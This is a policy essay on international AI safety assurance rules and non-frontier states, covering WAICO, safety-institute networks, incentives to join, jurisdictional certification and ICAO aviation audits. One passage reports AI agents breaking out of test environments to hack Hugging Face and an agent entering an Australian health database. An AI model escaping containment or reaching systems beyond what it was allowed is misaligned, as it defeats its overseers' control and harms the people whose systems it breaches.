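# Designing International AI Safety Rules That Also Serve Countries Without Frontier AI

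## Frontier states, other states and the meaning of safety assurance

International AI safety rules are agreements between countries on how the makers of AI systems should show that those systems are safe enough to train, sell or use. Only a few countries host the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Nearly all other countries import these systems, so their hospitals, banks and ministries run foreign companies' models and rely on safety evidence gathered abroad. International rules would have to work for both exporters and importers, whose stakes in them differ greatly. It is an open question whether the same rules can make AI safer, give importing countries real power and help them develop.

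### Who has the models, the chips and the testers

A *frontier state* is a country that hosts developers of the most capable AI systems. A *non-frontier state* hosts no such developer, whatever its size or income, so Norway and Laos are both non-frontier states. Most non-frontier states are developing countries, which is why much of the argument is about development.

The United States and China are frontier states by any definition. The status of Britain and France is less clear. Google DeepMind has its head office in London but an American parent company, and France has Mistral AI, so whether either country counts depends on how far down the ranking of developers one draws the line.

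*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN's scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries. These figures probably overstate the gap in ordinary computing because they cover only the largest machines, but those are the machines that matter for training frontier models.

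Developers are just as concentrated. When France invited AI executives to the G7 summit at Évian in June 2026, it named six established companies, five of them American-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Salesforce, Meta and Mistral AI.

Early access for testing goes mostly to the governments of countries where frontier developers are based. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release. An American executive order of June 2026 adds a voluntary scheme under which developers give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. Tanner and colleagues note that nobody yet knows whether the two arrangements will connect. Some foreign officials also get early access to American models. In late 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed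 the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Most importing countries have no comparable access.

### What safety assurance involves

*Safety assurance* means assessing whether an AI system is safe enough and showing the result to others, through testing, audit, certification or a reasoned argument.

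Suppose a developer in California wants to sell a model to a power company in Zambia. Before release, the developer tests whether the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power stations, and writes up the results and the safeguards it has added. An outside body, such as a government institute or a private auditor, then repeats some of the tests, reads the developer's records, talks to staff, and reports how far the evidence supports the developer's claims. The Zambian regulator, which may have only a summary of that report, must then decide whether to rely on the finding, ask for more information, or keep the model away from the grid.

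The regulator cannot see much of what it needs to know, including whether the version on sale is the one that was tested, whether anyone tried the model on the equipment that Zambian power stations use or in the languages their operators speak, and who paid the auditor. It could look into most of this with its own testers, but without them it has to trust the report or reject the product.

An *assurance provision* is a rule that requires someone to produce, check or accept such evidence. A duty to produce evidence falls on the Californian developer and costs Zambia nothing, but a duty to accept it falls on Zambia. Accepting the evidence would spare the country the expense of testing but would also prevent it from deciding for itself.

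### The Safety Assurance Framework

At the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, in Venice in 2024, leading Chinese and Western researchers agreed on a Safety Assurance Framework, the most developed joint sketch of such a duty by scientists from both sides. Gardels reproduced the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

The framework starts from the red lines listed in the group's earlier Beijing statement. These are things no AI system should be able to do, such as replicate or improve itself autonomously, deceive its creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction. Developers must demonstrate to their domestic authorities that the systems they develop or deploy will not cross these lines.

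How much a developer has to demonstrate depends on the model. Early-warning thresholds mark the capability level at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing is enough for models below the thresholds, but for those above them the developer should submit a *safety case*, a structured argument that the design keeps the probability of harm low. The scientists recommend this because testing gives only a coarse picture of a model and cannot support a guarantee. For the most advanced systems, the safety case should also cover the company, including its incentives and lines of accountability.

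States should mandate regular testing and independent audits before deployment, with enough access to staff, systems and records for auditors to verify the developer's claims. For models above the thresholds, states "could" also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment, which makes the strongest check in the framework optional. Monitoring continues after release and includes automated checks that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and a safe shutdown if someone runs the model outside the conditions the safety case covers.

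The scientists propose much less at the international level. They want a body that brings together national AI safety authorities, ensures that states adopt minimum measures (model registration, disclosure and tripwires), and eventually audits the regulations of different jurisdictions. This comes close to *jurisdictional certification*, in which an international body finds that a country's regulation and enforcement meet an agreed standard. They also suggest *conditional market access*, which here means allowing trade in AI products or chips only with countries that meet the standard. And they ask states to work towards mutual recognition, under which each country accepts the others' frameworks as good enough.

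This scheme leaves a gap for the Zambian regulator. The developer's duty is to an American authority. Zambia could take part through mutual recognition, which requires it to have a framework for others to recognise, or through a body of national safety authorities, which requires it to have such an authority. The recommendations contain no voting rule for that body and no provision for countries that would join with nothing to certify.

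The scientists make one proposal that a country without frontier AI could use, which is to create global funds for safety and verification research that eventually grow to a third of AI research and development spending. Part of the money would go to methods that let a state check a developer's test results without exposing confidential material. If these methods work and importing countries can get them, their regulators would depend much less on trust.

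### Three powers that make up standing

*Standing* is a state's recognised power to help make the rules, to refuse obligations they would place on it, and to claim the benefits it is due under them.

The power to make rules would give Zambia a vote on, for example, whether tests for power-station software must cover the older equipment common in poorer countries. The power to refuse would let it turn down a model, or decline to be bound by a new standard, without a penalty under the regime. Any sovereign state can already ban a product, but the regime would recognise the ban as legitimate, so other members could not retaliate. The power to claim would entitle Zambia to things that others owe it, such as the full test report or training for its inspectors. These claims often concern *benefit sharing*, which means giving other countries AI models, computing power, skills or money derived from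 frontier AI.

A state can hold any one of these powers and lack the others. A country with a vote but no claims can help shape rules that bring it nothing, while generous benefits without a vote leave a country dependent on the donor's goodwill. The first report of the UN's scientific panel draws a similar distinction. According to Tanner and colleagues' summary, it attributes the AI divide to unequal access to the technology and unequal capacity to influence how AI develops.

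### Who belongs to what

In 2024, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. This count is usually used to measure exclusion. Newer bodies have since reduced that exclusion, though by less than their membership lists suggest.

**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** was open to all 193 UN member states at its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, along with companies, researchers and civil society. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website describes it as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing practice, at which "every country has a seat at the table of AI".

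The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance cannot make rules. Its first session, held in Geneva, led to a non-binding summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who saw four areas of "emerging convergence". One, as reported in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, is that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Another is that the UN offers a distinctive place to convene. At a meeting of policy specialists later in July, several participants called the Geneva session a glass half full, and more than one saw it as the first genuine chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. The Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

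**The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** provides evidence to the Dialogue. It has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year remit. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by an overwhelming vote, over strong American objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, deliberately left policy recommendations out of the first report because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This has drawbacks, but a shared account of the risks is still useful to a government with few experts of its own. The panel does not certify products, so it could not tell the Zambian regulator whether to trust a particular model.

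The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is the one new body with a founding treaty and a voting rule. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) records that 29 countries signed in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more joined soon afterwards, and SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37: sixteen in Asia (where it places Russia), thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. Klerk.ru's Russian report *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* puts the later total at 38. China is the only clear frontier state on SESEC's list, which includes neither the United States nor any member of the European Union.

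Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, analyses the agreement article by article. WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching supply and demand among members, building capacity, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. They do not include inspection, certification or penalties. Magliveras raises the possibility that WAICO might adopt binding principles without a further treaty, but the listed functions give no strong indication that it would.

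A Council of the member states makes the decisions. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council first tries for consensus, and if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. With the 29 original signatories, the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would carry a decision if all 20 voted. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two-thirds.) With 38 members, the quorum is 26 and 18 votes are enough, which is fewer than half of the membership.

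On paper, the other members could outvote China. The Council counts all votes in a single pool and has no *double majority* rule, which would require a majority in each of two groups or by each of two counts. But formal votes may matter less than money and location. China proposed the organisation, hosts it and is the depositary of its treaty.

Member states pay dues according to the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a member's ability to pay. This is a modest case of *differentiated obligations*, duties that vary in content or timing with a country's capacity. Other governments, companies and individuals may also contribute if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes.

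A country like Zambia, which signed in July, gets a vote. It can also leave on a year's notice, though that is a blunt way of refusing. The benefits are listed as shared aims, and Magliveras describes no entitlement that a member could enforce. SESEC leaves open whether membership will bring real pluralism or the gradual adoption of Chinese-led standards.

It is also uncertain whether WAICO legally exists yet. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, and Russia's government accepted it by decree the same month. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date of entry into force, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, and China and Russia make only two of the three required ratifications. Magliveras also worries about the low threshold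 because, with three members, two would form a quorum, and if one of them abstained, the other could decide alone.

Adding WAICO to the original seven initiatives would shrink the 2024 count of 118 excluded countries, but not by much. Five of WAICO's 38 signatories (Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa) already counted as included through the G20's AI principles, so at most 33 of the signatories were among the 118, and at least 85 countries would still be outside.

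**The International Network of AI Safety Institutes** is far smaller and closer to the work of testing. The United States launched it in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine other founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Kenya was the only African country among the founders, and China was not included. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, mention the network in connection with American work on joint testing of frontier models. It is based on a mission statement, not a treaty, so it has no binding obligations to its members and cannot impose any on them. Members gain practice in testing alongside better-equipped colleagues.

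The United States has also been building a coalition around supply chains. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, which covers semiconductors, AI and rare earths. The Pax Silica declaration is not binding, and by the end of June 2026 it had 24 signatories, including Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Tanner and colleagues describe planned awards linked to Pax Silica of between $1 million and $50 million for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with a pilot in Panama's ports.

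The American and Chinese groupings already overlap. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Kenya helped found the safety institutes' network and also belongs to WAICO.

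## Why states would join, and why frontier states might want them in

Whether a government would join a safety assurance regime depends on what it wants from AI, and many governments said what they wanted at the United Nations in September 2026. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's general debate mentioned AI, compared with statements from five delegations four years earlier. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control.

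### What governments asked for

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted AI to have rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape", because AI will affect every state. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects this statement and the others from that week. Mottley was claiming a say in making the rules, which is one part of standing. That claim leaves open how strict the rules should be. Türkiye went further and called for a UN convention on AI.

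Argentina wants as few rules as possible. President Javier Milei argued that government control over innovation lets some people limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and offered tax incentives and limited liability to companies operating with AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps).

Nigeria sounded close to Argentina when its vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Jahangir and Hendrix describe this as pushing back against a risk-first approach. The full speech, in allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), is milder. In it, Shettima compares AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. He blames much of the anxiety on distrust and invites the world to work with young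 Nigerians. He does not object to safety testing, and Nigeria's parliament has been considering rules of this kind. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe a Nigerian bill with provisions for risk assessment and penalties, one of four AI bills that passed second reading together in December 2024.

Pakistan and India worry more about restrictions on who may build AI. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that Pakistan takes calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions hold the others back. According to Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026), Dar wanted universal UN forums to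 deal with these questions and praised the China-led WAICO, which Pakistan helped to found.

India's UN ambassador told the Security Council in November that the risks of AI were real and that states must address them without hesitation, as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reports. But India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities. India would probably resist a regime that limited who may train large models, even one in which it had a vote.

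The Democratic Republic of the Congo asked for money and skills as well as a say in AI standards. Its prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, backed a proposed fund for building AI capacity and linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals such as cobalt. Its foreign minister, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had too little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). South Africa also mentioned its minerals, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

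Rich countries without frontier developers had different priorities. Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and consideration of a possible international institution. Norway's government said 22 leaders supported the appeal at its launch.

Non-frontier states therefore want different things, and no single offer would attract them all. Barbados might join in return for a vote, the DR Congo would probably want the fund, and India would want assurances about its own models. Argentina might see an advantage in staying out. This is only a rough guide, because speeches to the General Assembly commit governments to very little.

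In the consultations before July's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). This summary does not separate frontier from non-frontier governments, and ranking a goal lower does not mean opposing it. Still, governments sign the treaties, and a regime that offered them only safety would leave out their top priority.

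### When joining pays

Suppose a small importing country is deciding whether to join a safety assurance regime, and its finance ministry scores every gain and loss on one scale. The numbers here are invented. Membership brings market access worth 4 and assistance, such as training for inspectors, worth 1. The country loses 5 by complying with the rules and 2 in forgone development, meaning useful services that arrive late or never because of the rules. The regime also makes frontier developers more careful, which spares the country 3 in losses from accidents and attacks.

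| | Join on the first offer | Join with more assistance | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| Assistance | +1 | +4 | 0 |
| Compliance | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Forgone development | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Avoided harm | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| **Total** | **+1** | **+4** | **+3** |

The country gets the 3 points of avoided harm whether or not it joins, because a safer model in California is safer for everyone who uses it. Under the first offer, joining is worth 1 point and staying out is worth 3, so the country would be 2 points worse off if it joined, even though the offer's total is positive. If the regime raises assistance from 1 point to 4, joining is worth 4 points, which is 1 more than staying out.

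In symbols, let *M* be market access, *A* assistance, *C* compliance, *D* forgone development and *S* avoided harm. The country gains by joining if

*M* + *A* + *S* − *C* − *D* > *S*

and since *S* is on both sides, this reduces to

*M* + *A* > *C* + *D*.

Avoided harm could be worth 300 and the decision would be the same. Telling governments how dangerous AI is may persuade them that the regime should exist, but it gives a government that expects others to run the regime no reason to join. The only benefits that change the decision are those reserved for members. (Lower costs change it too. Cutting compliance from 5 to 2 has the same effect as the extra assistance.)

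A vote on the rules can be a reserved benefit. If the country values that vote at more than 2, it will join on the first offer, and the frontier states will have given up some of their control instead of money.

The capacity fund that the DR Congo supports is a harder case. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his proposal for such a fund in November at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). If every UN member can draw on the fund, it may do a great deal of good, but it gives states no reason to accept safety duties, because they would get the assistance either way. If only members of the safety regime can draw on it, states have a reason to join, but the fund becomes the kind of gate that Pakistan complained about. Easy entry terms would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

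If the market in the example was open to everyone before the regime began, the 4 for market access is a penalty for staying out rather than a reward for joining. With the larger assistance package, the country would then join and end up with 4, the same as it had before the regime existed.

The example assumes that the country's decision has no effect on how safe AI is. If staying out would reduce the avoided harm from 3 to below 1, the country should accept even the first offer. Frontier states would then have a reason to pay for its membership, because its absence could harm them too.

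### Whose absence would make AI less safe

Economists call something a *public good* if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can exclude those who did not pay. The avoided harm in the example is a public good, and the country that stays out is a free rider. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, applies this idea to AI and distinguishes three ways countries' contributions can combine.

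Imagine four countries that put 9, 7, 4 and 1 units of effort into safety.

- **The total counts.** The world gets 21 units of protection, and an extra unit helps equally wherever a country spends it. The comparison is with the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries.
- **The weakest contributor counts.** The world gets 1 unit. Extra effort by the leading country is wasted, and the only useful place to spend is the country at the bottom. Disease surveillance works roughly like this, because an outbreak can start where nobody is looking and then cross borders.
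- **The strongest contributor counts.** The world gets 9 units. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to prove that a system will behave as specified, everyone can use it, and the other three countries' efforts add nothing.

Blomquist and colleagues find all three patterns in AI safety. The specific work determines which pattern applies and how many countries a regime needs.

Progress in safety research depends mostly on the strongest contributor. A small AI-importing country can benefit from the research without contributing, and this makes nobody less safe, so research gives frontier states little reason to offer it incentives to join. Frontier states do have to share their results, because otherwise the discoveries protect only them.

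One careless developer of frontier models can undo the caution of the rest, so safety in training them depends on the least careful developer. The weak link can only be a country that hosts such developers or could attract them, which rules out countries like Laos that lack the computers to train a frontier model.

Safety in the use of AI depends on every country. A criminal group could run a capable model from a country with no monitoring and attack banks anywhere. But the banks have their own defences, so one unmonitored country does not reduce the whole world's safety to its own level. Safety in use therefore falls somewhere between the first two patterns. Every country's effort helps, and effort in the least protected countries probably helps most.

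### Everyone at once, or a small club first

The fear that developers will move is a common argument for wide membership, but it is a poor reason to include every UN member, because few could host frontier training. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions, and Blomquist and colleagues call the same danger "regulatory flight". Milei's offer to the Assembly came close to openly inviting developers to move. But a developer that moved its frontier training would need chips, electricity and data centres on a scale that few countries besides the United States and China could offer. The threat of flight is a good reason to include those few, and it would become a better reason for wide membership if training became much cheaper.

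Harm from AI already crosses borders. According to the Center on International Cooperation, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

Both incidents began with an American company, so they show why Australia should want the United States inside a regime, but not why the United States should need Australia to follow the same rules. Frontier states need information from importing countries, because a fault that first appears in a bank in Barbados may be present in every copy of the model. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, asked the Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according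 to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

Importing countries would want something in return for their reports. At the Barbados summit, someone asked Mottley what should happen if an AI agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She supported holding the laboratory behind the model accountable and agreed that the government should be able to urgently cut off access to models, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*.

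Deliberate misuse is different because a single country outside the rules can be a real danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A country with no such plans would have to change little under this kind of ban, so its burden of compliance should be much smaller than the 5 in the example.

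Legitimacy is the hardest argument to measure. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". This view suits a company that would like governments to share the responsibility, but it may still be right. Legitimacy also matters in practice, because an international rule on the use of AI works only if regulators in importing countries apply it, and they have less reason to apply one that ignores their problems.

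Okolo and Raji give an example of how rules differ depending on who writes them. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The African Union's AI strategy has categories for environmental harm, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the erosion of indigenous knowledge. A standard drafted without African governments would probably omit some of these categories.

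Britain, which has a leading testing institute, also favours wide rules. Its foreign secretary told the UN Security Council that Britain wanted a system of assurance around model development and was working towards a single set of global principles and standards (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A single set would let exporters prepare their evidence once instead of separately for each market.

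Speed is the main attraction of starting with a small club. The first Global Dialogue, open to every country, ended in a non-binding summary. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that when states discussed new institutions in 2024, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. Guterres now wants an inclusive framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. That timeline looks optimistic given this record. The United States and China have instead pursued a narrow deal on AI incidents.

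A universal regime might also lack its most important member, the United States. Without it, the regime could have 192 members and still miss most of the developers it was meant to cover. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He wanted governments to build their own expertise and cooperate by sharing best practices. A small club would not necessarily solve this problem, since Washington might object to binding rules from any international body.

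A club could work if its members gain so much from safety that they would provide it even if nobody else contributed. Blomquist and colleagues call such a club a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson. The United States and China may form one, in which case free riders matter less than the joining example suggests. But they are also rivals, and Blomquist and colleagues warn that great powers could worsen the race between them if they act without coordination.

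Secrecy is a good reason to restrict some documents to a smaller group, but a weak reason to keep most countries out of the regime. Some safety work also makes models more capable. For example, a better understanding of a model's inner workings helps people supervise it and may help them build a more powerful one. Frontier states will not share such methods with 190 governments. But much of what an importing country needs is easier to separate from capabilities, such as monitoring tools, testing protocols, incident response procedures, and shutdown mechanisms.

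Starting with a small group of countries puts those that join later at a disadvantage. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, notes that Maas's account of how norms form relies on small, like-minded groups settling them first, even if this leads to fragmentation. The founders will have chosen the tests before other countries join, which fixes much of the cost of compliance. If a standard assumes a well-equipped national laboratory, Britain can meet it at almost no cost, while Zambia would have to spend a great deal. Wagner made the same objection at the Security Council.

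It is probably best to use different memberships for different tasks. Controls on frontier training can start with the states where frontier developers are based and the few to which they could move. Incident reporting and bans on misuse should be open to every country from the beginning, because each missing country makes them less valuable. If a club of states goes first, its founding agreement should set the terms for joining and give later members the right to reopen the standards, since the founders will have little reason to offer either once the rules suit them.

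## Certifying countries and making trade depend on it

A small club of countries can make others want to join by controlling access to its markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applied this principle by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, with market access conditional on certification. The proposal was modeled on similar systems in aviation, shipping and finance, with which poor countries have decades of experience.

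### The International AI Organization

The organisation would start by agreeing minimum standards with national regulators. Trager and colleagues give an example in which each member would have to license any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, the company training it, and any data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. They suggested a training threshold of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and expected it to change as algorithms improved. A licensed data centre could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer.

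The organisation would then examine whether each country had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. It would normally leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. For example, an American regulator would inspect OpenAI, and the organisation would inspect that regulator.

Members would refuse imports of products that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and they could also refuse to sell those countries chips and models. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review that found international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

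Trade sanctions usually have a free-rider problem because each government would rather leave the punishing to others. Trager and colleagues try to reverse this by making the trade bans a condition of certification. A country would have to write the bans into its own law and would risk losing its certificate if it stopped enforcing them. Members would then have to coordinate to avoid enforcement. But the requirement would make the regime harder to launch, and if one large market left, others might follow.

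### What it would offer a country with little AI of its own

Trager and colleagues word the import ban in more than one way, and its effect on a country like Zambia depends on the wording. In the strict version, members admit only AI products whose entire supply chain is in certified countries. A Zambian company that adapted an American model to Bemba and sold the result in Kenya would lose that market if Zambia had no certificate. In the looser version, only the country where the developer trained the AI needs a certificate, so the company could keep selling as long as the United States was certified.

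The export ban would probably matter more, because it would reach countries that only use AI. Without a certificate, Zambia could not buy members' chips and might lose access to their models. Trager and colleagues treat a certificate as necessary but not sufficient for supply, since exporting governments also restrict chips for other reasons. Zambia could therefore do everything the organisation asked and still get no chips, because the certificate would not entitle it to any.

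Zambia would also have to enforce the bans itself. If China stayed outside the regime, certification would require Zambia, a WAICO signatory, to refuse Chinese AI products. For a country that buys from both China and the regime's members, this could be a greater burden than all the paperwork.

Trager and colleagues accept that small and poor states could not build a full AI regulator, so they would let such a state ask the organisation to monitor its companies. The organisation's staff would do the technical checks, and the state would impose any penalties. This would save the state the cost of setting up a technical agency, keeping it up to date and securing the confidential data it collected. Foreign buyers might also trust an outside inspector more than a local one.

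This would be useful to a country with a few start-ups or a large data centre, but it would do little for a Zambian regulator deciding whether a Californian model is safe for the power grid. The organisation would monitor a company only on behalf of the state with jurisdiction over it, here the United States. Zambia would learn that the American regulator met an international standard, but it would not get the test report.

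Dividing the work between national and international inspectors protects frontier developers' secrets. National regulators would inspect the most advanced models, so international staff would not need to see how those models work. Some standards would still depend on secret knowledge. For instance, a limit on training computation becomes too loose once somebody finds a more efficient way to train, and a company that has found one will not want to announce it.

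For such cases, Trager and colleagues suggest copying how the International Atomic Energy Agency handles intelligence from its members. Only a few staff would see the information, after signing nondisclosure agreements, or the director general would hear it in a private briefing. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the technical reason. That would keep the secret, but other members, even those on the organisation's board, would have to judge the rule without knowing what it was for.

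Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the organisation's structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, no such organisation exists. The Venice scientists call for something similar, an international audit of national AI rules, but neither WAICO nor Pax Silica conducts such audits.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, argued that the regime could start with a few major players. The obvious candidates are the United States and China. The regime's prospects look poor for now because Washington is hostile to global governance of AI. But the three institutions it is modeled on have been running long enough to show how it would treat weaker states.

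### Aviation: audits, help and a twenty-year ban

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits governments' supervision of flying. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* explains the method. Auditors work through a list of standard questions, 790 in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of eight parts of a country's oversight, which run from its aviation law to how it deals with the problems its inspectors find. Auditors mark each answer satisfactory or not, and the country's score is

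score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100.

ICAO counts only the questions that apply to a country, which matters a great deal to small states. Suppose 90 of the 790 questions do not apply to a country, perhaps because nobody there designs or builds aircraft, and its answers to 490 of the other 700 are satisfactory. The country scores 70%. If ICAO counted all 790, it would score 62%, losing marks for not regulating an industry it doesn't have.

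ICAO publishes each country's scores. In serious cases it also announces a *significant safety concern*, meaning that the state is not supervising its airlines, airports or air traffic services well enough. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* page, this does not necessarily mean that any particular airline or aircraft is unsafe.

Governments can close their markets to another country's airlines, which ICAO cannot do. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs its own assessments of whether foreign regulators meet ICAO's standards. It rates the country's regulator, not individual airlines, and if the regulator fails, the FAA can keep all of that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related policies.

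Kyrgyzstan's experience with aviation safety shows how audits, assistance and market access are connected. The EU banned the country's airlines in 2006 because of shortcomings in its safety oversight, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan removed from EU aviation safety blacklist* (2026). In 2016, an ICAO audit found two significant safety concerns, which Uniting Aviation's *Ensuring No Country is Left Behind, resolving significant safety concerns* describes as problems with the certification and continuing oversight of airlines.

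Kyrgyzstan got help through No Country Left Behind, ICAO's programme for states that struggle to meet its standards. Trager and colleagues report that experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training on site, and that Kyrgyz staff received donated courses in France, Britain and Singapore. ICAO (2018) describes a three-day visit at which its experts and Kyrgyz inspectors drew up a plan for a national safety programme and worked on personnel licensing and airline certification. The country resolved both concerns. Kazakhstan had resolved one in a similar way in 2016, and ICAO (2016) noted that the work did not reduce local air services.

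The EU did not lift its ban until 2026. bne IntelliNews' *Kyrgyz airlines welcomed back to EU skies* (2026) reports that the flagship airline, Asman, started as a regional carrier because of the ban. Central Asian Light's *Kyrgyzstan and EU Agreed to Remove Kyrgyzstan From Aviation Blacklist* reports that the Kyrgyz government called an ICAO audit the key factor in the EU's review. The audit therefore helped to open the market, but the EU made its own decision, years after ICAO's two concerns were resolved. An AI certificate would be worth far more if members had to accept it.

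For most countries, passing a law is easier than hiring inspectors and acting on their findings. The table gives ICAO's average audit scores for 2024, in per cent. The last column is a plain average of the eight parts of the audit and differs slightly from ICAO's overall scores, which depend on the number of questions in each part.

| Region | Aviation law | Qualified staff | Continuing inspection | Resolving problems | All eight parts |
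|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North Atlantic | 85 | 67 | 77 | 70 | 77 |
| Middle East | 84 | 63 | 68 | 61 | 75 |
| South America | 78 | 66 | 62 | 64 | 73 |
| North America, Central America and Caribbean | 75 | 64 | 58 | 57 | 66 |
| Asia and Pacific | 69 | 57 | 63 | 57 | 66 |
| Western and Central Africa | 83 | 61 | 48 | 36 | 63 |
| Eastern and Southern Africa | 74 | 60 | 46 | 38 | 61 |
| **World** | **78** | **63** | **63** | **57** | **69** |

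Western and Central Africa scores almost as high as Europe on aviation law but about half as high on resolving problems. Over ten years, its score for law rose from 68% to 83%, while its score for resolving problems rose from 29% to 36%. The International AI Organization would require countries to have a law and be able to enforce it, so many African states could probably meet the first requirement fairly soon but fail the second for years.

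More recent figures are similar. ICAO put the world average at 69% for 2025 and named the same three weaknesses: resolving problems, qualified staff and inspection. The African Civil Aviation Commission's presentation *ICAO Global Safety Goals and Abuja Targets in Action* (2026) gives Africa an average of 62.2%. ICAO (2025) added targets on underfunded regulators and staff shortages to its safety plan for 2026–2028.

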